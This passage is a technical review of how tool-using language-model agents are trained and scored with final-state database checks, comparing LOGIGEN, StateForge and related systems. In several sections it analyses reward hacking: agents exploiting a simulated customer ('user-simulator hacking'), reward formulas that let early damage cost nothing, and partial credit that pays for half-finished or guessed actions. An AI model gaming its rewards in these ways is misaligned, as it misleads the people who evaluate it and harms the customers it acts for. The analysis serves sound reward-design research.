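$$J_U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U}\Big[\Pr\big(\phi(s_{\text{final}})=\phi(s_{\text{target}})\big)\Big].$$

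Every verdict inside the brackets can be correct, and $J_U$ can rise while the same quantity for a different simulator falls.

In LOGIGEN's sample task, for example, the director has to hold back the hotel request until the flight is settled. An agent could learn that a phrase such as "please list everything in your request" makes DeepSeek-V3.2 reveal the hotel request immediately. The agent would then book the right flight and hotel, and the checker would be right to pass it. With a customer who doesn't respond to that phrase, the agent might stop after booking the flight and leave the hotel unbooked.

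Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to draw out extra hints or favourable replies in this way, which they call "user-simulator hacking", but they print no conversations that show it. The agent may instead have overfitted to a narrow range of wording. They also describe only one run at each temperature, so the step at which the score began to fall could be partly due to chance. The contrast between the two test simulators is still good evidence that the agent's skill depended on which simulator it was talking to.

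#### Testing the simulator

The most useful test, which Zeng and colleagues ran, is to give the agent the same tasks at regular intervals during training, but with a different model playing the customer. If the agent's score rises with the training simulator but falls with the other model, it is overfitting. A developer who uses the second simulator to decide when to stop training needs a third for the final test.

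Raising the temperature makes the simulated customer's replies more varied, but they still come from one model. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several models as customers, giving them different personalities, and having them interrupt or make mistakes.

The simulated customer's language can also matter. Chen had simulated customers write in either English or Chinese and counted a conversation as stalled if the agent sent at least five nearly empty replies in a row. For one agent, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of stalled conversations from 6.5% to 13.2% in retail but lowered it from 9.7% to 4.3% in airline. The switch did not clearly change the success rate in either domain. A developer who tested only retail might have concluded that Chinese-speaking customers cause the stalling.

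The simulator also needs tests, with a scripted agent in place of the trained one. The scripted agent can ask the director to list every request at the start, and the director should mention only the flight. It can offer a flight above the director's limit, which the director should refuse. Finally, it can offer an acceptable flight, and the director should say yes and stay in the conversation until the agent has booked it, unlike some of the simulated customers in Cao and colleagues' airline cases.

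## Using the check in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In SFT, the check runs once, before training begins. In RL, it runs throughout training.

### From a teacher's attempt to training examples

In LOGIGEN, two models act out a task like that of the customer who wants a 600-dollar economy flight and a corrected trip purpose. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer, using the task description. The teacher, a version of the same model that reasons before it answers, has the policy and the tools. The conversation continues until the simulated customer outputs a stop signal or the turns run out. A program then compares the database with the target. If the distance is 0, the conversation goes into the training set. Otherwise, it is discarded.

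Producing a trajectory costs 1.43 yuan on average (about 20 US cents), most of it for the teacher model. Zeng and colleagues trained on 20,000 trajectories that passed the check, going through the set twice in batches of 64, for a total of only 625 model updates.

AgentScaler uses more filters. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, collected more than 30,000 tools and grouped them into over 1,000 domains, each with its own database. They sample a sequence of tools, execute it and write a request for it, so every task comes with reference calls and a final state. An attempt then has to get through up to three filters:

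1. The first removes malformed conversations and those whose reasoning is badly repetitive.
2. The second compares the final database with the reference state.
3. The third applies when the reference calls only read data. It requires the agent to make the same calls with the same arguments.

The third filter is needed for read-only tasks because an agent can pass a state comparison on them by doing nothing. Exact matching, like reference matching, rejects some correct attempts, but these false rejects do less harm in SFT than they would in RL.

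Fang and colleagues keep attempts in which a tool returned an error, as long as they pass the filters, because they want the model to learn to carry on after a failure. Their training objective averages over the tokens the agent wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{T}}\log\pi(x_k\mid x_{<k}).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ contains the tokens of the agent's tool calls and replies. The customer's messages and the tool results stay in the context, $x_{<k}$, but the model doesn't learn to write them. $\mathcal{T}$ also includes the failed call, so the model learns to make the mistake as well as repair it. A developer could instead keep the failed call in the context but remove its tokens from $\mathcal{T}$.

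### Choosing the shortest attempt

StateForge samples several attempts at each task and keeps the most efficient one that passes. Fei and colleagues don't define efficiency, but they presumably mean the fewest steps. This rule removes repeated calls, pointless lookups, and many mistakes.

Choosing the shortest successful attempt can also remove careful steps that don't change the database. In the travel portal, an agent that summarizes the booking and waits for a "yes" needs at least one more turn than an agent that books without asking. Both reach the target state, so this rule would keep the attempt that broke the policy. A developer who wants short examples should first run coded checks for policy violations on the trajectories and then choose the shortest of those that pass.

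Fei and colleagues split the selected trajectories into single turns, each with everything before it as context, which gives 34,782 SFT examples. If the selected trajectories had about 69 turns each, in line with the 69 tool calls per task, those examples would come from only about 500 trajectories. The maximum is 5,091, one for each of the 1,697 tasks in each of three forms. Either the selected trajectories are much shorter than the reference runs, or most of the possible trajectories are missing from the data. Fei and colleagues don't report how many attempts passed.

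### What the teacher can't solve

Keeping only successful runs shifts the training data toward easier tasks. In LOGIGEN, 74.2% of the teacher's runs succeed. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the teacher solves them 95% of the time, while the other half are hard and it solves them 53% of the time, which gives about that average. With one attempt per task, hard tasks would make up only 36% of the training data.

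More attempts help. If the teacher solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When the teacher attempts each task four times and one passing attempt is kept, hard tasks make up 49% of the data. But tasks the teacher can never do contribute nothing, and the student may have the most to learn from them.

The bias also helps remove faulty tasks, because a competent teacher usually fails a task whose target is wrong. In the earlier hotel example, the reference run also cancelled the flight, so a teacher that cancels only the hotel fails the check and the task is dropped. A faulty task survives only if the teacher makes the same mistake as the reference run. That is more likely when both runs come from the same family of models, as in LOGIGEN, where DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced the reference runs.

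One response is to generate more tasks of the kinds the student fails. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorPilot*, define 100 behaviours, such as carrying an identifier from one call to the next or recovering from an error, and test the model on 50 tasks for each. If $s_k$ is its success rate on behaviour $k$ and $B$ is the number of new tasks, behaviour $k$ gets

$$Q_k=B\,\frac{1-s_k}{\sum_j (1-s_j)}.$$

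A behaviour that the model fails 60% of the time therefore gets three times as many new tasks as one it fails 20% of the time. This improves the mix of tasks but doesn't remove the teacher's limits, since a teacher's attempt still has to pass the check to enter the SFT data.

### Full requests, staged requests and disturbances

The way a task unfolds matters as well as its difficulty. StateForge produces trajectories of three types for the same target.

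In the first type, which Fei and colleagues call Direct, the agent gets the whole request at the start.

In the second, Progressive, a controller reveals the request in stages. It might first ask only for the flight. After each action it checks the database, and it asks for the new trip purpose only once the flight is there and nothing else has changed. The partial targets have to be nested:

$$\Delta^{(1)}\subsetneq\Delta^{(2)}\subsetneq\dots\subsetneq\Delta^{(K)}=\Delta.$$

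A later stage may add changes but can't alter earlier ones. If one stage sets a counter to 1 and the next would raise it to 2, the system has to combine them. This keeps the target simple, but it also means the user never asks the agent to replace a flight it has just booked, which real customers often do.

In the third type, Recovery, the agent gets the full request, but the controller disturbs the environment while the agent works. It may overwrite something the agent has finished or remove a condition that the next step needs. Before accepting a disturbance, the system runs a repair on a copy of the database to confirm that the agent can still reach the target.

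Fei and colleagues tested the types by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on different mixtures. The table shows percentage scores. The shopping column is the share of carts that the agent filled correctly under budget and promotion rules, and the last column is the average of the three τ²-bench domains.

| SFT data | Shopping | Airline | Retail | Telecom | τ²-bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
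| None | 35.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Full requests | 40.8 | 72.0 | 78.6 | 90.0 | 80.2 |
| Full and staged requests | 43.3 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 96.5 | 84.9 |
| All three types | 42.5 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 99.1 | 85.3 |

Every trajectory behind these examples had passed an exact state check, yet training only on full requests, which state everything at the start, lowered the τ²-bench average by 4.2 points. Telecom accounts for about 3.3 of those points. In Telecom tasks, the agent guides a customer through a phone repair and finds out what is wrong along the way, so full requests were plausibly poor preparation. However, the model had a perfect Telecom score before training, so that score could only stay the same or fall.

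Adding staged requests recovered the loss. The evidence for adding disturbances is weaker. They added 0.4 points to the average, but the airline score fell by 4 points, which is two of the domain's 50 tasks. Each mixture also adds trajectories to the previous one, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

### Turning the comparison into a reward

RL doesn't need a teacher, because the model learns from its own attempts. The simplest reward is the check's result, which is 1 if the final state matches the target and 0 otherwise. An attempt that makes nine of ten changes correctly gets 0, the same as one that makes none.

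LOGIGEN's progress score measures how much of the initial distance the agent has removed. If $D_t$ is the distance from the target after turn $t$ and $D_0$ the distance at the start, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$P_t=1-\frac{\min(D_t,D_0)}{D_0}.$$

The reward for a turn is the change in progress, or a fixed penalty if a database rule rejects the call:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}P_t-P_{t-1} & \text{if the call succeeds}\\ -\lambda & \text{if it violates a rule.}\end{cases}$$

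When the task is to book a flight and correct the trip purpose, the distance starts at $D_0=3$. Booking the right flight lowers it to 2 and earns a reward of 1/3. Correcting the purpose then lowers it to 0 and earns 2/3. The second reward is twice as large only because an updated row counts twice.

The changes in progress cancel when added up. If the database rejects $m$ calls in an attempt of $n$ turns, the total is

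$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t=P_n-P_0-\lambda m.$$

An agent therefore can't collect reward by repeatedly making a correct change and undoing it.

StateForge gives one score at the end. Let $N$ be the number of changes that the target requires, $M$ the number that the agent made correctly, and $U$ the weight of its unwanted changes. The score is

$$R_{\text{goal}}=\frac{M}{N+U}.$$

The score weights an unwanted record by the number of separate values in it, which Fei and colleagues call its leaves. In their example, a task requires two changes. The agent makes only one and adds an unrelated record with two leaves, so it scores $1/(2+2)=1/4$.

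The full reward is $0.9R_{\text{goal}}+0.1R_{\text{format}}$, where the format score rewards well-formed tool calls and a proper ending. In the example, if four of the agent's five calls were valid, its format score would be at most 0.8 and its full reward at most 0.305.

The table shows how the three scores apply to the travel task, assuming that StateForge's rule treats each of the nine columns in the hotel table as one leaf.

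| What the agent does | Pass or fail | LOGIGEN's progress | StateForge's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Books the right flight only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Corrects the purpose only | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Does both but also books a hotel | 0 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Only books a hotel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does both correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

StateForge treats booking an unwanted hotel as much worse than leaving the work half-finished, while LOGIGEN treats it as just as bad as failing to book the flight. StateForge's ranking is better for a customer who has to pay for the hotel.

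### Damage that costs nothing

The cap in LOGIGEN's formula, $\min(D_t,D_0)$, stops progress from falling below 0, so the formula doesn't penalize damage that an agent does before it has made any progress.

| Order of calls | Distance afterwards | Progress | Reward for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: unwanted hotel | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent: right flight | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent: right purpose | 1 | 0.67 | +0.67 |
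| Second agent: right flight | 2 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| Second agent: unwanted hotel | 3 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Second agent: right purpose | 1 | 0.67 | +0.67 |

The second agent loses 1/3 for booking the hotel. The first loses nothing for it, because the distance rises from 3 to 4 and the formula counts both as 3. Its correct flight booking then earns no credit, because it only brings the distance back to 3. Both agents get the same total, but the first agent's loss falls on the flight booking instead of the hotel booking. An agent that hasn't made any progress could book ten hotels without receiving a negative reward.

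When the right outcome is an unchanged database, $D_0$ is 0. With the cap and the small constant in the denominator, the published formula then gives a progress score of 1 whatever the agent does. A forbidden refund in such a task would still lower the pass-or-fail reward, but not the reward for the turn.

Without the cap, the early hotel booking would lower progress to −1/3, and the first agent would lose 1/3. Tasks that require no changes would need a separate rule, such as a fixed penalty for each changed row.

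StateForge's ratio has a related gap. If the agent has made no correct change, $M=0$ and the score is 0 for any value of $U$. An agent that deletes half the database and makes no correct change therefore gets the same $R_{\text{goal}}$ as one that only reads it.

### A group of eight attempts

LOGIGEN's RL stage runs eight attempts at each task, and GRPO compares them. Suppose that two succeed and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The advantages are

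$$A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73,\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx-0.58.$$

Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers it in the six others. It also limits how much one update can gain from changing any probability. A success counts for more when successes are rare. If six of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only 0.58.

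If the model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in $0.95^8$, or 66%, of groups, and every advantage in those groups is 0. Huang and colleagues try to avoid such tasks by making four attempts at each task before RL and keeping those that the model solves at least once but not every time. A task with a 5% success rate has only about a 19% chance of being kept, so this filter also removes most of the hardest tasks.

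GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, which is a problem when the agent makes a mistake and then repairs it. Suppose the agent tries to book a 1,200-dollar flight without requesting approval, gets an error, and then books the flight properly. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces the rejected call just as strongly as the correct one. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) makes the same criticism of rewards based only on the outcome. *TAPO* (2026), which trains search agents, notes that GRPO can also reward a tool call in one attempt and punish an identical call in another that failed for some other reason.

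### LOGIGEN's correction for single turns

Zeng and colleagues' variant, turn-aware GRPO, uses the reward for each turn to lower the advantage of bad ones:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\min(r_t,0).$$

$A_i$ is the ordinary advantage of attempt $i$. A turn that loses progress or breaks a rule gets a lower advantage, and a turn that makes progress gets no bonus. Zeng and colleagues leave out bonuses because a step that makes progress may not be the best one, and they don't want the model to settle on it too early.

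This stops the model from learning a mistake only if the penalty, $\lambda$, is large enough, and the paper gives no value for it. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, for example, a rejected call in a successful attempt from the group with two successes would have an advantage of $1.73-0.5=1.23$. Because this is positive, training would still reinforce the mistake, though less than the turns around it.

The table repeats the calculation for other groups, and for a permitted turn that loses a third of the progress.

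| Successes out of eight | Ordinary advantage of a success | After a rule violation ($\lambda=0.5$) | After losing 1/3 of the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.04 |

In general, if a share $p$ of the group succeeds, a bad turn in a successful attempt gets a negative advantage only when

$$|r_t|>\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

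A permitted turn can lose at most all of the progress, so its $|r_t|$ is at most 1. The condition then requires more than half the group to succeed. So on hard tasks, where agents make most of their mistakes, the correction can't train the model to avoid harmful but permitted steps in a successful attempt.

The penalty can still help across the whole group, because the same mistake will often appear in failed attempts. Suppose a rejected call occurs in one of the two successes and three of the six failures. Under ordinary GRPO, the four advantages add up to $1.73-3\times0.58$, which is about 0, so training doesn't clearly discourage the call. With the illustrative penalty, the sum is about −2.

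The correction also depends on the progress score being right. In the earlier example, the agent that started by booking an unwanted hotel had $r_t=0$ for that turn, so turn-aware GRPO wouldn't correct the booking. It would correct the same booking only if the agent had already made some progress.

Zeng and colleagues compared turn-aware GRPO with ordinary GRPO at two model sizes. With 8 billion parameters, the turn-aware version reached a stable reward much earlier and finished with a higher reward. With 32 billion, it was still faster, but its final reward was only slightly higher. They suggest that a larger model can learn which steps mattered without the turn-aware method. The turn-aware version also did better on τ²-bench at both sizes. The difference at 8B is more convincing than the small one at 32B, which could be chance because the results appear only as curves, with no repeated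 runs.

### Trying both choices from the same state

A developer who can restore the database can test whether a step was good more directly, by going back and trying a different one. Yuan and colleagues do this after SFT. They stop the model at selected points in an attempt and save the state. They then sample several next turns, restore the saved state before each one, and let the model finish the task. If one turn leads to success and another to failure, the two form a preference pair.

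They train on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The training objective includes only the turn where the two runs diverge.

This method credits a turn by its consequences. In the travel portal, if the agent corrected a rejected booking, the run would succeed just as it would after a correct first try, so the rejected booking would produce no pair. Booking the wrong flight would usually produce one, because the agent can't delete the extra row. Any mistakes in the check carry over to the pairs, and the method needs a complete run for every alternative.

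Yuan and colleagues obtained only 1,150 pairs, but training on them raised the model's average τ²-bench score across retail and telecom from 85.1% to 88.2%. That is a good improvement for so little data, though part of it may come from the additional training itself.

### Sparse or partial reward

Developers have to choose between a sparse reward, which pays only for complete success, and partial credit. Experiments so far point in different directions.

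The main argument for partial credit is that it lets the model learn from tasks it can't finish. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, found that full successes were too rare to be useful at the start of RL, so it rewards the agent for each check that an attempt passes.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compares rewards over four or five training runs each. The untrained model scored 0.522 on average. Training with pass-or-fail rewards lowered this to 0.484, while partial credit spread evenly over all turns raised it to 0.563. A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage over pass-or-fail rewards, so the exact formula may matter less than giving some failed attempts more reward than others.

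Concentrating the credit on particular turns did worse, averaging 0.510, and assigning it to turns at random gave about the same result. This can be reconciled with LOGIGEN's finding, because turn-aware GRPO still spreads credit for success over the whole attempt and only subtracts from bad turns.

Sparse rewards did better in two other experiments. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains a model to pick the database columns needed to answer a question. It reports that rewarding only the exact set improved this skill by 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 for partial credit. With partial credit, the full system also ended up 1.5 points below where it had started, possibly because the model learned to choose plausible but incomplete sets.

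*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports 68% success with a sparse reward and 54% with partial credit. But the two runs used different learning rates, and the paper attributes 70% of the 14-point gap to that difference. The reward and all other factors account for only about 4 points, so the result is weak evidence against partial credit.

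The two kinds of reward also encourage different behaviour. Suppose that the agent has corrected the trip purpose but hasn't determined which flight the customer wants, and that a guess would be correct with probability $q$. Under a pass-or-fail reward, stopping earns 0 and guessing earns $q$ on average, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever $q > 0$.

Under StateForge's ratio, stopping earns 1/2. A wrong flight adds an unwanted record, and with one leaf for each of the twelve columns in the flight table, the score falls to $1/(2+12)=1/14$. Guessing pays only if

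$$q+\frac{1-q}{14}>\frac12,$$

that is, if the agent is more than about 46% sure. The better choice is usually to ask the customer. Both rewards encourage this indirectly, because asking raises $q$.

StateForge's ratio doesn't discourage every guess. When the agent has to change a field, such as the trip purpose, guessing a wrong value gets the same score as leaving the old one.

Partial credit can also reward half-finished work that is worse than no work at all. If the task is to transfer money between two accounts, an agent that withdraws the money from one without depositing it in the other scores 1/2 for making one of two required changes, while an agent that changes neither account scores 0. The check should count such changes as a single requirement, or the environment should make both in one tool call.

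LOGIGEN combines ordinary advantages with penalties for bad turns, which may teach the model to avoid acting on tasks it can't yet do. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the ordinary advantages are 0 and only the penalties remain. An attempt that breaks a rule is then penalized, while one that only asks questions is not. Training on successful examples before RL makes groups where every attempt fails less common, and Zeng and colleagues do this with about 3,000 trajectories.

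A reasonable compromise is to use the pass-or-fail reward whenever at least one attempt in a group succeeds, and partial credit only when none does, so that half-finished attempts never reduce the advantage of a complete one. But GRPO scales advantages within each group, so the best of eight failures could get as large an advantage as a real success. The developer should scale the advantages down in groups without a success, and periodically check that the share of fully correct attempts is rising along with the partial scores.

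## Measuring what the training achieved

LOGIGEN, StateForge, Agent World Model and Davinci-Tool all raised their models' scores on τ²-bench, in some cases by more than 40 points. It is harder to tell how much the state check contributed, because each system also supplied new tasks and environments, and usually demonstrations by a stronger model.

### LOGIGEN, stage by stage

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes in two ways. The first was SFT on all 20,000 verified trajectories, and the second was SFT on about 3,000 trajectories followed by RL. The table shows percentage scores on τ²-bench.

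| Model | Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 38.6 | 30.5 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| 8B | 3,000 demonstrations | 59.1 | 44.0 | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| 8B | 3,000 demonstrations, then RL | 79.5 | 54.7 | 81.3 | 71.8 |
| 8B | 20,000 demonstrations | 74.1 | 61.5 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| 32B | None | 53.3 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 40.7 |
| 32B | 3,000 demonstrations | 65.3 | 50.8 | 71.9 | 62.7 |
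| 32B | 3,000 demonstrations, then RL | 85.1 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 79.5 |
| 32B | 20,000 demonstrations | 82.0 | 64.0 | 86.6 | 77.5 |

RL adds 16.8 points to the score of the 32B model trained on 3,000 demonstrations. This gain is the paper's best evidence for state-based rewards, because the model has no teacher demonstrations to imitate during RL.

A model trained only on the full set of demonstrations does almost as well, though. Zeng and colleagues present the two-point difference at 32B as a gain from RL over SFT, but the RL model was first trained on the smaller set of demonstrations. They report no model trained with both the full SFT and RL.

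At 8B, whether SFT or RL scores higher depends on how the domains are weighted. RL scores 5.4 points higher than SFT in retail, or about six of the 115 tasks, and 6.8 points lower in airline, or about three of the 50. SFT leads by 72.1 to 71.8 when each domain counts equally, but RL would lead by 75.8 to 74.5 if each task counted equally.

A high average success rate also hides unreliable behaviour. The 32B SFT model succeeds on 81.6% of retail attempts, but it succeeds on all four attempts for only 56.1% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be $0.816^4$, or 44%. Failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, but on many tasks the model still succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

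The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, scores 80.4 on the same benchmark, so the student's 77.5 is roughly what ordinary distillation would produce. The evaluation lacks a control model trained on the same teacher's trajectories without the state filter. About three-quarters of the teacher's attempts passed the check, so an unfiltered set would contain mostly the same data, and the filter's effect might be small.

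The RL model scores higher than the teacher in retail (85.1 against 81.1) and lower in telecom (88.6 against 96.2), so it isn't simply a copy of the teacher.

### StateForge on newer base models

Fei and colleagues started from Qwen3.5 models, which were already good at this benchmark. Even before they trained it, the 4B model scored higher than LOGIGEN's 32B model does after RL.

| Model | Training | τ²-bench average | Shopping | BFCL-v3 multi-turn |
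|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 84.40 | 35.83 | 25.25 |
| 4B | SFT | 85.33 | 42.50 | 27.00 |
| 4B | SFT, then RL | 91.17 | 43.33 | 27.25 |
| 9B | None | 88.93 | 40.83 | 25.00 |
| 9B | SFT | 90.57 | 45.83 | 26.63 |
| 9B | SFT, then RL | 91.74 | 46.67 | 26.75 |

Both base models had a perfect telecom score, so the whole τ²-bench gain comes from airline and retail. RL hardly changed the scores on the other two tests. The shopping percentages are consistent with a set of 120 carts. If that is the size, the 4B model filled 43 carts correctly before training, 51 after SFT and 52 after RL.

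The RL gain on τ²-bench is surprising because every RL attempt began with the complete request, whereas τ²-bench customers reveal theirs in conversation. SFT on complete requests alone had lowered the τ²-bench average. Starting with the complete request also meant that the agent had no simulated customer to overfit to during RL.

Training also made the 9B model worse at asking for missing information. On the part of the BFCL test where the request leaves out a necessary detail and the agent has to ask for it, the model's score fell from 27.5% to 22.5%, mostly during SFT.

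### Three datasets, one base model

Fei and colleagues also ran SFT on the 4B model with data from EnvScaler and from EnvFactory, a system that builds environments from online resources. They kept the base model and training settings the same.

| Training data | Environments | Tasks | SFT examples | τ²-bench average | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 84.40 | 35.83 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | About 26,500 | 74.09 | 11.67 |
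| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | About 9,000 | 68.60 | 15.00 |
| StateForge | 544 | 1,697 | 34,782 | 85.33 | 42.50 |

Fei and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't equalise the training budget or isolate any one design choice, so it is weaker evidence for StateForge's data than it first appears. Each run made three passes over its data in batches of 256, which gives about 408 updates for StateForge, 311 for EnvFactory and 105 for EnvScaler. The amount of text also differs, because an example can be anything from one turn to a whole conversation.

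Differences in the amount of training don't easily explain why the other datasets made the model worse. The model trained on EnvScaler's data received the fewest updates but dropped the most on τ²-bench, whereas less training would normally change a model less.

The teacher model is a more likely cause. Song and colleagues produced EnvScaler's trajectories with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 2025. Zeng and colleagues list a τ²-bench score of only 58.7 for a much larger Qwen3 model. Fei and colleagues were therefore probably training a model that scores 84.4 to imitate a weaker one.

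Filtering the trajectories may also matter. Song and colleagues describe using the teacher's trajectories directly for SFT, and on a sample of 50 tasks this teacher met only 63% to 67% of the conditions on average. The data still helped older student models, raising Qwen3-4B from 33.4% to 38.2% on the original τ-bench and from 25.4% to 34.9% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

For Davinci-Tool, Yuan and colleagues adapted part of their data from EnvScaler, and that part also has 191 environments. But they used a newer teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and kept only trajectories that met every condition. Training on this part alone raised their 30B model's score from 52.4% to 82.0% on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Their base model was much weaker than Qwen3.5-4B, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but it suggests that EnvScaler's environments weren't the main problem.

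None of this compares state checks with another way of judging success, because all three systems in Fei and colleagues' comparison use final-state checks.

### Transfer to unfamiliar tools

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models by RL in 526 of Agent World Model's environments and tested them on three benchmarks whose tools differ from those used in training. They did not design Agent World Model's tasks around any benchmark.

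| Model | Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 54.92 | 15.83 | 6.15 |
| 4B | EnvScaler | 54.06 | 28.96 | 4.47 |
| 4B | Agent World Model | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |
| 8B | None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| 8B | EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Agent World Model | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |
| 14B | None | 61.25 | 36.69 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Agent World Model | 70.18 | 39.03 | 12.29 |

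Training with Agent World Model raises every score, which is good evidence of some transfer. EnvScaler's models do better on τ²-bench, but both score below the untrained models on the other two tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing tasks EnvScaler derives its environments from may overlap with τ²-bench.

Most of the BFCLv3 gain comes from short tasks. The 8B model's score rose by 26.7 points on tasks that need the fewest calls and by 1.1 points on those that need the most. Its score for recognising when no tool fits fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to rewarding correctly formatted calls, which always encourages tool use.

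Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the interface. Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks so that agents reach everything through two general tools, one that lists the available tools and one that calls them. If the models trained with the same two tools, they had an advantage over models that hadn't.

The amount of conversation history the model received also made a large difference. Agents in this system receive only a short window of recent turns, and Wang and colleagues trained them under the same restriction. When they trained and tested the 4B model with full histories instead, it scored 55.35 on BFCLv3, 15.92 on τ²-bench and 6.15 on MCP-Universe. Those scores are within half a point of the untrained model's, so at this size the environments and rewards achieved almost nothing without the shorter history.

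The number of environments mattered too. Training in only 10 made the 4B model much worse, 100 gave substantial gains, and 526 gave more.

#### Davinci-Tool

Yuan and colleagues report larger gains. They compare their data with Toucan, a dataset of about 1.5 million trajectories recorded on tool servers. All four rows below use the same 30B base model, and the τ²-bench results exclude the airline domain.

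| Training | Retail | Telecom | BFCL v4 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 36.0 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| SFT on Toucan | 65.8 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 22.5 |
| SFT on Davinci-Tool's data | 73.7 | 96.5 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 79.8 | 96.5 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

Training on Davinci-Tool's data raises the telecom score by 60.5 points, but training on Toucan, which Zeng and colleagues class as a dataset without state comparison, raises it by 53.5. A large telecom gain is therefore weak evidence for state checks, and LOGIGEN's biggest gains are also in telecom.

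The MCP-Atlas result is more impressive. The benchmark uses varied tool servers. The scores correspond to 15 of 89 tasks before training, 47 after SFT and 50 after DPO, compared with 20 for Toucan. The teachers differ here too, since Toucan appeared in 2025, before Davinci-Tool's teacher existed.

Tasks that cross several environments seem to account for much of this gain. Training on them alone raised the MCP-Atlas score to 47.2%, compared with 28.1% for tasks from existing software. The cross-environment set has fewer trajectories (8,545 versus 13,824), but they are twice as long on average, so it contains more text.

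#### Learning to reach states without instructions

Training agents to match states can help even when nobody writes a task. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a program take random actions in two text-based worlds, one with household chores and one with science experiments. They then rewarded agents for reproducing observations the program had reached.

This training alone raised a 4B model from 33.5% to 44.9% on ordinary household tasks but lowered it from 23.6% to 21.0% on science tasks. It was more useful as preparation for ordinary RL, after which the model reached 92.0% on household tasks and 55.5% on science tasks, compared with 86.1% and 49.6% for RL alone. The prepared model had more training in total, and Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the computing budgets.

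### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Published scores for EnvScaler's 8B model show how little a comparison between papers can support.

| Results listed by | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, original τ-bench | 36.0 | 53.6 | – |
| Zeng and colleagues, τ²-bench | 36.0 | 53.6 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, corrected τ²-bench | 31.5 | 49.6 | 32.7 |
| Fei and colleagues, τ²-bench | 50.0 | 53.5 | 14.9 |

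The first two rows are identical, so Zeng and colleagues' comparison on τ²-bench appears to include scores from the older benchmark. The other rows differ by up to 18.5 points in a single domain.

Wang and colleagues report an average of 39.03 for their 14B model. Fei and colleagues list the same three domain scores for it but an average of 37.62. The averages differ because the first weights every task equally and the second weights every domain equally.

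The simulated customer varies too. Zeng and colleagues tested LOGIGEN's models with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, while many of the scores they compare against come from tests with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.2 also simulated the customer during LOGIGEN's training, and they found evidence that agents can overfit to it, so the main results would be more convincing with GPT-4.1 scores as well.

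The training domains also resemble the test domains. LOGIGEN's scenarios include travel booking, after-sales support and telecom troubleshooting, which closely match the three parts of τ²-bench. This may not be a serious problem, because scores hardly differed when Song and colleagues trained separately on the half of their environments most similar to BFCL's and the half least similar. But they measured similarity from descriptions and didn't repeat the test for τ-bench, where a model could learn the usual rules about refunds and cancellations from similar training domains.

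Small differences may also be chance. Suppose that two models each succeed on about 80% of $n$ tasks, with one independent attempt at each. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{n}}.$$

On the 279 tasks in τ²-bench, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 3.4 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. Repeating attempts and testing both models on the same tasks reduce this uncertainty, but they don't show how much the result would change if the developers trained the model again.

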